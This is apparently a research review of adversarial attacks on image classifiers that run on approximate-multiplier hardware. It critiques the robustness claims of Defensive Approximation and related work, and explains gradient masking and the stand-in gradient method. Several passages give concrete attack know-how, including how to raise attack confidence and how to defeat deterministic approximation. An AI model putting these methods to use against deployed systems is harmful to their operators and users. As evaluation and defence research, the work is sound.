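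Some attacks need no queries to the target. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) trained target classifiers on 5,900 handwritten digits and substitutes on 5,900 different ones, with their ordinary labels. Attacks built on the simpler substitutes transferred about as well when the attacker had only a fifth of that data. The classifiers only had to tell 8s from 9s, which is an easy task, but the result suggests that keeping the weights secret offers limited protection when similar data is public.

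### The margin condition

Let $z_i(x)$ be the exact network's score for class $i$, and suppose that at a given image the chip changes each class score by at most $e$. The correct class can then gain at most $e$, and the highest other score can drop by at most $e$. The same limits hold in the other direction, so the chip's margin $\tilde g$ satisfies

$$g(x) - 2e \;\le\; \tilde g(x) \;\le\; g(x) + 2e$$

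If an adversarial example has a margin below $-2e$ on the exact network, its margin on the chip must also be negative, so it fools the chip. The table shows four cases for $e = 0.5$.

| Margin on the exact network | Possible margin on the chip | Label on the chip |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | −2.2 to −0.2 | Wrong |
| −0.05 | −1.05 to 0.95 | Right or wrong |
| 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | Right or wrong |
| 1.2 | 0.2 to 2.2 | Right |

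The scores here are the last layer's raw outputs, before any conversion to probabilities. An $e$ of 0.5 is large if the network's typical margin is 2 and small if it is 20.

The DeepFool example with a margin of −0.06 is in the uncertain range of any chip with $e$ of 0.03 or more. An attack that stops at the boundary is therefore a poor test of whether approximation protects a network. In one experiment by Guesmi and colleagues, 1% of Carlini-Wagner examples carried over to the approximate network, compared with 28% of PGD examples. The margin condition is consistent with that difference, but it doesn't explain why DeepFool examples carried over more often (17%) than those from the fast gradient sign method (12%).

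An attacker who suspects approximate arithmetic can raise $\kappa$. A successful example is guaranteed to carry over if $\kappa$ is above $2e$, and an attacker who doesn't know $e$ can raise $\kappa$ as far as the perturbation budget allows. The extra perturbation can be modest. Suppose the margin starts at 3.0 and falls by 2.0 for each unit of $L_2$ distance. The label on the exact network then flips at a distance of 1.5. With $e = 0.5$, transfer is certain beyond a distance of 2.0, which is a third further.

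Experiments on ordinary transfer attacks mostly support this reasoning. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, transfer between networks rose with $\kappa$ and approached 100% at a $\kappa$ of about 20. *TREND* (2020) attributes the poor transfer of DeepFool and of Carlini-Wagner at $\kappa = 0$ to low confidence, and reports that raising $\kappa$ to 30 improved transfer but required larger changes. However, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 classifiers of ImageNet photographs and found that a higher $\kappa$ helped only slightly. Its attacks transferred more easily between networks that shared an architecture and differed only in depth. Networks that share all their weights are even more alike, so a much smaller $\kappa$ may be enough for attacks to transfer between them.

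Defenders can use the same inequality. If a verifier proves that the exact margin stays above $2e$ for every image within the budget, and the error bound $e$ holds for all of those images, the proof also covers the chip. Proving only that the margin stays above zero is not enough to cover the chip.

### How the same error can help the attacker

Suppose the chip's errors lower the margin of an unmodified image from 3.0 to 2.0, which an $e$ of 0.5 allows. The label is still correct, so an accuracy test doesn't detect the change. An attacker then adds a perturbation that lowers the margin by 2.5 on either network. The exact network's margin falls to 0.5 and its label stays correct, but the chip's margin falls to −0.5, so the chip mislabels the image.

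If errors of the same size go in the other direction, the chip's margin starts at 4.0. A perturbation that lowers both margins by 3.5 then leaves the exact network's at −0.5 and the chip's at 0.5, so it fools only the exact network. Both cases can occur on the same chip with different images, and a bound on $e$ is not enough to tell which is more common.

An attacker may miss an example that fools only the chip, because it fails on the exact copy. A minimum-change attack never produces such an example, since it continues until the copy misclassifies the input. But an attacker who runs PGD with a fixed budget and submits every result, including those that fail on the copy, will sometimes fool the chip.

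How researchers count successes matters for the same reason. The transfer tables in Guesmi and colleagues include only examples that fool the exact network, so they can show that approximation makes an attack less successful but not that it makes one more successful. Siddique and Hoque can detect both effects because they test both networks on the whole test set at each attack budget, although their figures also include images that the approximate network gets wrong without any attack.

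Hao and colleagues produced inputs that fool only one version of a network on purpose, using quantisation. Moving a ResNet50 classifier from 32 to 8 bits lowered its accuracy on about 30,000 photographs from 72.1% to 70.1%. Behind that small net change, 1,510 images went from right to wrong and 925 from wrong to right. The researchers then searched for perturbations that maximise

$$p_{32}(l \mid x) - c\,p_{8}(l \mid x)$$

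where $p_{32}$ and $p_8$ are the probabilities that the 32-bit and 8-bit networks give the correct class, and $c$ is usually 1. Across three architectures, this attack fooled the 8-bit network and left the original correct on 92.3–97% of images. Ordinary PGD against the 8-bit network managed this for only 30.2–50.9%, mostly because its examples fooled the original as well. An engineer who replays one of the purpose-built images on the original network will see the correct label and may conclude that there was no attack.

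That attacker had both networks, which is more than partial knowledge. An attacker who had only the 8-bit network and used distillation to rebuild the original still succeeded on 71.1–96.2% of images. An attacker who has only the exact network and doesn't know the chip's arithmetic cannot target the difference between the exact network and the chip's version of it in this way.

The 8-bit networks were also trained for two more rounds, so their weights differed slightly from the originals, which may explain some of the disagreement. Training against attacks greatly narrowed the gap. On a ResNet50 trained this way, the purpose-built attack succeeded on 12.8% of images and PGD on 10.5%.

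### What error-propagation theory says about $e$

The margin condition is only useful to someone who can estimate $e$. The most relevant theory is the December 2025 analysis by Alahakoon and colleagues, which extends their formula for the error of a single sum to whole networks. They measure the distortion of a layer by its squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squared errors of all the layer's outputs. If layer $k$ produces a matrix of $n_k \times p_k$ outputs, each the sum of $m_k$ products, the expected total over all layers is

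$$\sum_k n_k p_k\,\big(m_k\sigma^2 + m_k^2\mu^2\big)$$

where $\mu$ is the multiplier's bias and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its error. In their tests with artificial errors in three ResNets, this total had a rank correlation of −0.862 with accuracy, so more distortion nearly always meant lower accuracy. ResNet-50, the deepest of the three, degraded first. Alahakoon and colleagues conclude that bias is the main cause of collapse.

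Their hardware test supports the formula better than that conclusion. They ran an image classifier on a reconfigurable chip with a corrected Mitchell multiplier, using twelve settings of the correction. (The text calls the network MobileNet, but the results table calls it ResNet-50.) Accuracy ranged from 72.4% to 77.5% and closely followed the predicted distortion. But the largest bias was only 0.0000185, with a standard deviation of 0.0262. In a sum of 576 products, the bias would have to be about 59 times larger to contribute as much as the scatter. The setting with the least bias reached 75.8%, while the most accurate setting had far more bias but less scatter. Scatter therefore explains nearly all the differences in accuracy in this test. The evidence for the importance of bias comes from the artificial errors, where the researchers could reduce the scatter as far as they liked.

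The analysis averages over random errors and does not model an attacker, who picks the image and so influences which products the chip computes. It also adds up the error each layer creates without accounting for the weights of later layers, which may amplify or shrink that error. The total is useful for ranking multipliers, but it can't be converted into a bound on the class scores.

The size of the error also does not determine its effect on the margin. If the chip raises every class score by 0.5, then $e$ is 0.5 but the margin does not change. If it multiplies every score by 1.2, a margin of −0.05 becomes −0.06 and the attack still works.

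Scaling up all of a classifier's scores by the same factor makes it more confident without changing the label of any image, attacked or not. For an approximate chip to resist an attack that fools the exact network, its errors must therefore affect some classes more than others. This weakens one explanation for the protective effect, from Guesmi and colleagues. They found that their multiplier, with its bias towards large products, made the classifier more confident, defining confidence as the margin measured in probabilities. On 1,000 digits, the share with confidence above 0.8 rose from under 20% on the exact network to 74.5% on the approximate one. They argue that an attacker then needs more noise to change the label.

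### Why attacks transfer

Demontis and colleagues approach the problem from the attacker's side, by asking how much a perturbation built on one model raises the loss of another. Let $J_t$ be the loss of the target. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$J_t(x+\delta) \approx J_t(x) + \delta\cdot\nabla J_t(x)$$

If the attacker moves a distance $\varepsilon$ along the gradient of the substitute, the target's loss rises by

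$$\Delta J_t = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla J_t(x)\|_2\,\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients of the two models. A white-box attacker gets $\cos\theta = 1$. In tests on handwritten digits and Android malware, substitutes whose gradients were better aligned with the target's generally gave better transfer.

Complex models, which fit their training data very closely, tend to have larger gradients and are easier to attack. They also make worse substitutes, because their loss is irregular and an attack on one can get stuck at a local optimum that the target doesn't have. For attacks on inputs, Demontis and colleagues therefore recommend simple, strongly regularised substitutes (models trained with a penalty on large weights).

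Sharing weights between the exact network and the chip mostly helps the attacker, because the gradients should be close to parallel and the attacker doesn't have to guess how complex the target is. Suppose the arithmetic adds an error to the chip's gradient that is half as long as the exact gradient and at right angles to it, as a random error in hundreds of dimensions nearly would be. Then $\cos\theta$ is $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or 0.89, so an attacker who doesn't know the multiplier still gets 89% of the effect available to one who knows the chip's arithmetic perfectly.

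The formula for $\Delta J_t$ leaves out the starting loss, $J_t(x)$, which arithmetic error also changes. In the example above, this error reduced the clean margin from 3.0 to 2.0, which could happen even if the gradients were perfectly aligned. Newer bounds include such differences between the models' losses. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) uses the largest gap between the two models' losses near the adversarial example, which plays much the same role as $e$. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) combines a measure of the difference between models with the worst result on the substitutes near the example. By that bound, the attacker should look for an example whose neighbours also fool the copy, instead of one that barely works at a single point.

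These results all assume that the loss changes smoothly with the input, and on an approximate chip it doesn't. The product of a fixed weight and a pixel can jump when the pixel changes by one level, so the slope of the loss at a single point is close to meaningless. The theory can at best apply to the average slope over a distance comparable to the perturbation. If so, irregular errors should disrupt small perturbations the most, and any protection from these errors should fade as the allowed perturbation grows.

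Irregular errors also complicate white-box tests. Demontis and colleagues note that attacking a smooth substitute sometimes works better than attacking the target directly, because a direct attack can stall on the target's uneven loss. They saw this in attacks on training data and cite earlier work that found the same for attacks on inputs. An evaluator who follows only the chip's irregular gradients could therefore overestimate its robustness, and should also try examples built on the exact copy.

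## Experiments that found approximation protects

The idea that approximate hardware can protect a neural network from adversarial examples comes from *Defensive Approximation*, which Guesmi and colleagues posted in 2020 and presented at a computer-architecture conference in 2021. They replaced exact multiplication in trained image classifiers with a very inaccurate version and found that most attacks built on the exact network no longer worked. Chip designers already want approximate multipliers because they save energy, so the protection would add no overhead.

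### The multiplier and the test networks

A 32-bit floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a mantissa that holds its digits. To multiply two numbers, a circuit adds the exponents and multiplies the mantissas, and the mantissa multiplication uses about 81% of the power. Guesmi and colleagues kept the signs and exponents exact because an exponent error can change a result drastically. They multiplied the mantissas with a 24 × 24 array of AMA5 cells.

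This design was chosen for its large errors. The result is too large 96% of the time and is off by a third of the correct value on average. In circuit simulations, the complete multiplier had 49% of the energy use and 29% of the delay of an exact one.

Guesmi and colleagues tested LeNet-5 on the MNIST digits and AlexNet on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They simulated the chip in software and used the approximate multiplier only in the convolution layers, which slide small grids of weights across the image. They did not retrain the networks. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 81% to 80%. For LeNet-5, the paper's text gives a drop of 0.01%, but its table lists 97.93% for the exact network and 97.67% for the approximate one. The drop in the table, 26 fewer correct labels on 10,000 test digits, is still small for such a crude multiplier.

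### Attacks built on the exact network

In their main experiment, Guesmi and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows everything except the chip's arithmetic. They used eight attack methods: the fast gradient sign method, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, a saliency-map attack that changes a few influential pixels, a local search that needs only the class scores, and Boundary and HopSkipJump, which need only the labels.

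They also tested a black-box attacker, who builds the attack on a substitute trained on the approximate network's answers. The table shows how often each attack fooled the approximate network.

| Attack | LeNet-5, built on exact network | AlexNet, built on exact network | LeNet-5, built on substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 12% | 38% | 22% |
| PGD | 28% | 31% | 0% |
| Saliency map | 9% | 32% | 13% |
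| Carlini-Wagner | 1% | 17% | 0% |
| DeepFool | 17% | 35% | 25% |
| Local search | 18% | 36% | 26% |
| Boundary | 17% | 37% | 27% |
| HopSkipJump | 2% | 12% | 0% |

The figure for the exact network is 100% in every case. In the first two columns, this is only because the examples were chosen for fooling the exact network, so it does not measure that network's failure rate at a fixed perturbation budget. The 87% in the paper's headline claim, that approximation makes LeNet-5 "87% more robust", is the average share of these examples that did not fool the approximate network.

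Half of the attacks (Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, Boundary and HopSkipJump) look for the smallest change that flips the label. By the margin condition, their examples should transfer poorly. Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump, which refine their examples most carefully, have the lowest transfer rates on both networks, as expected. Guesmi and colleagues don't report testing Carlini-Wagner with a higher confidence parameter $\kappa$, which would make transfer more likely.

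The PGD results are better evidence for the defence, since PGD with a fixed budget normally ends well past the decision boundary. Only 28% and 31% of its examples transferred. However, the paper doesn't state the budget for these tests, or whether PGD stopped as soon as the exact network gave a wrong label. A follow-up paper, *Defending with Errors* (Guesmi, Alouani and colleagues, 2022), made PGD run all its steps even after an early success, "to ensure a stronger adversary", but reprinted the older transfer results unchanged, so it's still unclear how strong the original PGD attack was.

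The black-box results are odd because all eight methods fooled the exact LeNet-5 100% of the time when attacking it through its own substitute. An example that barely crosses a substitute's decision boundary should sometimes fail to fool a separately trained network. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2017) cites earlier work in which attacks through substitutes succeeded about 80% of the time on small datasets. Perhaps Guesmi and colleagues again counted only the examples that fooled the exact network, but they don't explain the result. If they did so for one network and not the other, the comparison exaggerates the protection.

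PGD's 0% success rate against the approximate network is also strange, because the cruder fast gradient method reached 22%. Part of the gap may arise because, as Galloway and colleagues mention, examples from iterative attacks generally transfer less well than those from single-step attacks. In their survey, Armeniakos and colleagues repeat the paper's claim that robustness against black-box attacks is 87.5% higher, though the average from the table is 85.9%.

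Guesmi and colleagues ran the Boundary and HopSkipJump attacks on the exact network or the substitute and then transferred the results. Running them on the device itself would have been a more direct black-box test, and an attacker could do this without a substitute because both attacks need only labels.

### Comparison with milder rounding

Guesmi and colleagues also tested two common kinds of reduced precision, because any change to the arithmetic might spoil an attack. The first was bfloat16, a 16-bit format with as many exponent bits as the 32-bit format but far fewer mantissa bits. All the fast gradient, PGD and Carlini-Wagner examples that fooled the 32-bit AlexNet also fooled the bfloat16 version.

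Even the Carlini-Wagner examples were far enough past the decision boundary to survive ordinary rounding, so the low transfer to the approximate network must come from that network's much larger errors.

The other comparison was with a 4-bit quantised network. 60% of fast gradient examples, 74% of PGD examples and 68% of Carlini-Wagner examples transferred to it, compared with 38%, 31% and 17% for the approximate network. Guesmi and colleagues call the 4-bit network "defensive quantization", after the method in *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019). That method combines quantisation with a training penalty that discourages each layer from amplifying small changes in its input. Guesmi and colleagues describe how they quantised the network but don't mention the penalty.

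The penalty is essential, because Lin and colleagues found that quantisation alone makes networks easier to fool. On CIFAR-10, under a fast gradient attack with a budget of 8/255, their full-precision network labelled 39.3% of images correctly and a plain 4-bit version only 19.0%. With the strongest penalty tested there, the full-precision network scored 49.1% and the 4-bit version 49.8%. The 2021 comparison therefore probably used plain quantisation, which Lin and colleagues warn against. The architectures also differed, since the quantised network had six convolution layers and AlexNet has five.

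Guesmi and colleagues also argue that attackers can reverse engineer a quantised network because it is deterministic, while the noise from their AMA5 multiplier depends on the input. But the multiplier is just as deterministic, since the same two numbers always give the same wrong product.

### The explanation from confidence

Guesmi and colleagues attribute the protection to the approximate multiplier's errors, which are largest for large products. When a filter in a convolution layer matches part of the image, the products are large, so the multiplier exaggerates the match. They tested one filter on six images of increasing similarity to it, and the gap between the approximate and exact outputs grew with the similarity. They believe these exaggerated matches carry through the network and raise its confidence, which they credit for the protection.

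Higher confidence alone does not change labels, and an appendix to the paper contains further evidence against this account. Guesmi and colleagues repeated the LeNet-5 transfer test with HEAP, an approximate multiplier they had designed earlier. HEAP has an average error of 12%, exceeds the exact product in only 34% of cases, and weakens the filter responses.

| Attack | Transfer to HEAP network | Transfer to AMA5 network |
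|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 16% | 12% |
| PGD | 30% | 28% |
| DeepFool | 18% | 17% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 6% | 1% |
| Boundary | 22% | 17% |
| HopSkipJump | 4% | 2% |
| Local search | 41% | 18% |
| Saliency map | 42% | 9% |

HEAP gave nearly as much protection against six of the eight attacks, when it should have given much less if exaggerated matches were the main reason for the protection. A simpler explanation that fits both multipliers is that large, irregular errors move the decision boundary, and examples that were close to the old boundary end up on the correct side of the new one. That would protect against an attacker who doesn't know about the errors, but it would not obviously stop one who does.

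### Attackers with full access

Guesmi and colleagues also tested a white-box attacker, who has access to the approximate network itself. Generating one adversarial example in their simulation took five to six days on a laptop processor with a modest graphics card, so they used only the Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks, on a small number of digits.

Both attacks needed larger changes to the image than on the exact network. The average $L_2$ distance was 1.23 higher for Carlini-Wagner and 5.12 higher for DeepFool. Changing all 784 pixels by about 0.18 each would give a distance of 5.12.

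The large difference between the two attacks' results suggests that DeepFool was working badly. Finding an adversarial example proves that the boundary is no further away than that example, but it may be much closer. On an irregular network, DeepFool's straight-line steps can head far from the nearest boundary, so most of the extra 5.12 is probably unnecessary distance. The 1.23 for Carlini-Wagner is better evidence of protection, though it too might shrink under an attack designed for this network.

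In the 2022 paper, Guesmi and colleagues made larger tests possible by switching to bfloat16, where the mantissa multiplier is only 8 × 8, and by running eight processes in parallel. One pass through the network then took 9 seconds for LeNet-5, 450 seconds for AlexNet and two hours for VGG-11, an 11-layer network that classifies ImageNet photographs. The new multiplier uses 19% of the energy of an exact 32-bit one. An exact bfloat16 multiplier uses 40%, so the approximation itself roughly halves the energy.

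The larger networks tolerated the errors less well. With approximate arithmetic in every convolution and fully connected layer, AlexNet kept the correct label on 85.7% of the images that the exact version got right, and VGG-11 on only 73.2%. This fits the error formula from Alahakoon and colleagues, since the multiplier is heavily biased. Keeping the first convolution layer exact raised these figures to 98.3% and 97.2%. Guesmi and colleagues therefore kept that layer exact when they attacked AlexNet and VGG-11, so their attack results are for partly approximate networks.

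The white-box results look unusually strong. Under 40-step PGD, the approximate LeNet-5 kept up to 85% accuracy at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, and AlexNet and VGG-11 reached 90% at a budget of 0.06. By comparison, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for adversarial training at about half that budget. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, is one of the strongest known defences.

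LeNet-5's 85% accuracy under PGD can't be a measure of robustness, because PGD failed to find damaging changes that its budget of 0.5 allowed. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, so an attacker with that budget can set every pixel to 0.5, which turns every digit into the same grey square. A deterministic network gives every copy of that square the same label, which is correct for only about a tenth of the digits. An attacker who knows nothing about the network can therefore reduce its accuracy to about 10%.

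### Gradient masking

This kind of failure, called gradient masking, occurs when adversarial examples exist near an input but the gradient doesn't lead to them. PGD then moves in unhelpful directions or doesn't move, and the evaluator may mistake the failed search for robustness.

Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs. One is that a single-step attack does better than an iterative one, although iterative attacks should be stronger when both have full access. Another is that attackers with less knowledge do better than attackers with more. It is also a warning sign if the attack success rate stays well below 100% at large budgets, or doesn't rise steadily with the budget.

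The 2022 results show most of these signs. The next table compares attackers who didn't know about the approximation with those who had full access to the approximate network. The white-box figures are the shares of images that the network misclassified under attack.

| Images and attack | Built on exact network (2021) | Full access to approximate network (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fast gradient | 12% | 20% |
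| MNIST, PGD | 28% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient | 38% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 31% | 10% |

In three of the four rows, the attacker who knew less did better. With full access, the single-step fast gradient method also beat PGD on both datasets. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because they come from different versions of the multiplier and the 2021 budgets are unknown. But full access should never make an attacker do worse, because a white-box attacker can ignore the approximate network's gradients and build the example on the exact copy.

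Guesmi and colleagues themselves identified small gradients as the cause. They report that the digits that stayed correct at every budget had an input gradient close to zero, and that stacking approximate layers makes many entries of the gradient vanish. They present this as part of how the defence works, but in the same paper they criticise earlier defences based on gradient masking because black-box attacks can defeat them.

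Higher confidence could by itself make the gradient vanish. With two classes, let $g$ be the margin between the scores and $p = 1/(1+e^{-g})$ the probability that the network gives the correct class. The gradient of the usual loss is then

$$\nabla_x J = -(1-p)\,\nabla_x g$$

As the network becomes more confident, $1-p$ shrinks towards zero. If each of five layers overshoots by a third, the scores grow about fourfold (ignoring the constants $b$, which don't grow). A margin of 3 becomes 12, and $1-p$ falls from 0.047 to 0.000006. The fast gradient method and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so the gradient's size doesn't matter until tiny entries are rounded to zero, when the attack stops changing the corresponding pixels.

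Binary networks, whose weights (and sometimes activations) are limited to 1 and −1, also appeared robust because the attack lacked a usable gradient. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, attacked a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with PGD. The binary version kept 78.01% accuracy, while the floating-point version fell to 0.04%. They then multiplied all the class scores by a constant before computing the loss, which restores the gradient without changing any predicted label. The binary network's accuracy under attack fell to 0.01%.

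Galloway and colleagues had seen a similar effect on MNIST. Their largest binary network kept 78% accuracy under a fast gradient attack with a budget of 0.3. A version with a learned factor that kept its internal values small had 16% accuracy, about the same as the full-precision network's 17%.

### The smooth stand-in

Athalye and colleagues also introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, the standard way to attack networks whose gradients are missing or misleading. The attacker runs the network forwards unchanged, but when computing the gradient backwards, replaces the operation that causes the problem with a smooth function that behaves roughly like it. The gradient is then slightly wrong, but over many steps it usually still leads to an adversarial example.

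For an approximate multiplier the natural stand-in is exact multiplication. The forward pass uses the chip's product $M(w,x)$. In the backward pass, the attacker takes

$$\frac{\partial M(w,x)}{\partial x} \approx w$$

which is the slope of the exact product $wx$. After each step, the attacker checks the new image on the approximate network and continues until that network gives a wrong label. To avoid the vanishing loss as well, the attacker can follow the margin of the raw scores or scale the scores down, as Gupta and Ajanthan did.

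Unlike the stand-in attack, the transfer attack replaces the chip's arithmetic with exact multiplication in both the forward and backward passes, so the attacker never learns whether the image fools the chip. Athalye and colleagues replaced the awkward step in both passes on two other defences. The attack failed completely against one and was many times less effective against the other than it was with the real forward pass. The low transfer rates in *Defensive Approximation* are therefore weak evidence of how well the stand-in attack would work.

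Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. The stand-in and related techniques broke six of those seven completely, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and broke the other partly. The public toolbox *advertorch v0.1* (2019) includes a ready-made version of the stand-in, so attackers no longer need to write the code themselves.

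Several of the defences that failed under closer testing were based on low-precision arithmetic. Lin and colleagues re-tested one that rounded the values inside the network after a saturating function. It scored 71.0% under white-box attack but only 61.6% under black-box attack, although a white-box attacker knows more and should lower the score further. The full-precision network scored higher under black-box attack, at 65.6%. According to Gupta and Ajanthan, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) showed that a small change to the attacker's loss function could defeat another defence, which combined several networks of different precision.

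Such tests are still standard. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) proposes a defence that cleans images before classifying them, and evaluates it in the white-box setting with the stand-in method. In hardware security, *Double Strike* (2026) breaks countermeasures that use approximation to hide information leaking from a chip.

*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) tests a defence that applies a fixed, public rule to distort the power measurements attackers use to work out what a chip is processing. At the strongest setting, one attacking model had 45.5% accuracy, which rose to 56.5% after the researchers retrained it on distorted measurements. They conclude that a deterministic distortion with a public rule is obfuscation rather than a robust defence. The AMA5 multiplier is also deterministic,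 and its design is public.

Guesmi and colleagues largely concede this in the discussion at the end of their 2022 paper. They write that the multiplier's noise is constant for a given input, and that they believe adaptive attacks are possible using a surrogate function that models the network's gradient, which is the stand-in method. They still list white-box robustness as a key contribution, without this qualification, on a web page about the original work.

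As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an attack on this design. Guesmi and colleagues have released code for the multiplier and the approximate layers, but the code's description lists no attacks. *Exploring DNN Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks Using Approximate Multipliers* (2024) tests attacks on newer designs.

The test would take little compute. The 2022 set-up takes 9 seconds per forward pass on LeNet-5, so 40 steps of PGD would take six minutes per digit. The backward pass would add almost nothing because it uses ordinary arithmetic. AlexNet would take five hours per image and VGG-11 a little over three days. It would be much faster to use a look-up table on a graphics card instead of simulating the circuit. A normal bfloat16 mantissa has only 128 possible values, so a table of 16,384 products would cover the whole mantissa multiplier.

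The 85% and 90% figures are unlikely to hold up. The transfer results are more likely to, at least against an attacker who uses a minimum-change attack and never learns of the approximation. But they only weakly support a safety claim, because the protection depends on the attacker neither guessing that the arithmetic is different nor pushing inputs further past the decision boundary.

As a remedy, Guesmi and colleagues suggest making the errors random, either in the circuit or in software. An attacker can respond by averaging the gradient over many runs, as Athalye and colleagues did against randomised defences. Two of the original researchers have since tried introducing the randomness during training instead. In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) lower a graphics processor's voltage while training a network, then run it at normal voltage, where its arithmetic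 is deterministic again.

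## Experiments that found approximation makes attacks worse

Guesmi and colleagues argued that approximation protects against attacks, based on two multipliers they had built. Siddique and Hoque tried fifteen others from a public library, and several made a network easier to fool than its exact version. Even for a single design, the effect can depend on the attack. In a pilot test, one approximate LeNet-5 was more accurate than the exact one under a PGD attack but far less accurate under an attack that only fades the image.

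### Multipliers and attacks

The multipliers came from EvoApprox8b, a library of 8-bit circuits. Siddique and Hoque put them in the convolution layers of LeNet-5 for MNIST digits and AlexNet for CIFAR-10 photographs. They rejected any multiplier that lowered accuracy below 90% on the digits or 75% on the photographs. As in the transfer tests by Guesmi and colleagues, the attacker had the exact network but didn't know about the approximation.

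Six of the ten attacks use the gradient: the fast gradient method, PGD and the basic iterative method (PGD without a random starting point), each with an $L_2$ and an $L_\infty$ budget. Of the four that need no gradient, one reduces the contrast and three add random noise, redrawing it until it fools the exact copy. The budget ε ranged from 0 to 2.

### Results on digits

The next table gives the percentage of digits that each LeNet-5 labelled correctly under $L_\infty$ PGD. M1 is the exact 8-bit multiplier and M2 to M9 are approximate.

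| Multiplier | No attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (exact) | 98 | 97 | 93 | 80 | 59 |
| M2 | 98 | 96 | 91 | 75 | 54 |
| M3 | 98 | 96 | 91 | 79 | 59 |
| M4 | 96 | 93 | 86 | 72 | 53 |
| M5 | 96 | 94 | 86 | 76 | 59 |
| M6 | 91 | 87 | 72 | 69 | 51 |
| M7 | 96 | 92 | 84 | 66 | 44 |
| M8 | 90 | 85 | 72 | 45 | 24 |
| M9 | 93 | 70 | 74 | 73 | 32 |

At a budget of 0.05, the attack lowered M9's score by 23 points and the exact network's by one. At 0.20, it lowered M8's score by 66 points and the exact network's by 39. No approximate network scored higher than the exact one at any budget, though M3 and M5 matched it at 0.20. At 0.25 and above, every network scored 0%.

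The $L_2$ attacks did less damage but showed a similar gap. With a budget of 2, M9 lost 36 points under PGD and the exact network lost 17. Under the fast gradient method, M9 lost 28 points and the exact network lost 9.

Siddique and Hoque argue that a multiplier with a lower mean error gives higher clean accuracy (accuracy without an attack) and therefore more robustness. They compare M7 (mean error 1.12%) with M8 (1.54%). M8's clean accuracy is six points lower, and it loses 11 points more under the basic iterative method at 0.20. M6 doesn't fit this pattern, because its clean accuracy is only one point above M8's, too close to tell the two apart, but it lost 40 points under PGD at 0.20, about as many as the exact network.

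Random noise also hurt the approximate networks more than the exact one. Under uniform noise with an $L_\infty$ budget of 1, the exact LeNet-5 kept 48% accuracy and the approximate ones kept between 13% and 38%. This noise uses almost no information about the network, so the approximate networks' greater losses under gradient attacks are probably due in part to a general fragility to altered images.

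### The 53% headline

The paper's best-known result is that an attack can cause a 53% accuracy loss in an approximate network but almost none, "as low as 0.06%", in the exact network. According to the text, this result is for M8 under contrast reduction with an $L_2$ budget of 1.5, but the plotted values don't match.

| Multiplier | No attack | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
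| M1 (exact) | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| M8 | 90 | 90 | 88 | 87 | 84 |
| M9 | 93 | 97 | 77 | 45 | 51 |

M8 kept its clean accuracy of 90% at a budget of 0.5 and lost only three points at 1.5, but M9 fell from 93% to 45%. The 53 points are the gap between the exact network's clean 98% and M9's 45% under attack, so they include five points that M9 had lost before the attack. The attack itself still lowered M9's accuracy by 48 points, while doing no visible harm to the exact network.

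The change was also slight. Contrast reduction moves every pixel towards a uniform mid-grey. A digit made only of black and white pixels is 14 units from that grey in $L_2$ (√784 × 0.5), so a budget of 1.5 covers about a ninth of the distance. This raises the black background from 0 to about 14 on a scale of 0 to 255.

M9's accuracy also rose and fell as the image faded. It was 97% at a budget of 0.5, above its clean accuracy, then 77%, 45% and 51%. A plausible cause is that the background pixels all take the same new value. For a given weight, the multiplier then makes the same error at every background position, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. Whether they lower accuracy depends on the entries in the product table for brightness 5, 9, 14 or 18. Random $L_2$ noise gives the background pixels different values, and M9 stayed at 93% under it even at a budget of 2. Siddique and Hoque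 didn't test this explanation, but anyone with M9's product table could.

If it is right, M9 can fail without an attacker, because haze or a camera with a slightly raised black level would fade an image in much the same way.

### Results on photographs

The AlexNet results are very different. Siddique and Hoque left out the gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 because the approximate networks stayed so close to the exact one. Under the strongest of the attacks they did plot, the approximate networks did better. With uniform noise at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.25, the exact AlexNet kept 37% accuracy and the seven approximate versions kept between 37% and 50%. At a budget of 0.5, the exact network kept 8% and the best approximate one kept 24%.

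These seven multipliers differed from those used in LeNet-5, and they barely changed clean accuracy, which stayed between 78% and 80%. The difference in results between the two datasets could therefore come from the multipliers, the architecture or the images.

### Does less knowledge help the attacker?

Siddique and Hoque also built examples on one architecture and tested them on the other, using the basic iterative method with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05. They conclude that attacks transfer better when the attacker knows neither the arithmetic nor the architecture. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack. (The paper labels the second source network as approximate, apparently by mistake.)

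| Images | Source of the examples | Approximate LeNet-5 | Approximate AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Exact LeNet-5 | 98 → 97 | 67 → 43 |
| MNIST | Exact AlexNet | 98 → 9 | 67 → 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | Exact LeNet-5 | 54 → 9 | 53 → 4 |
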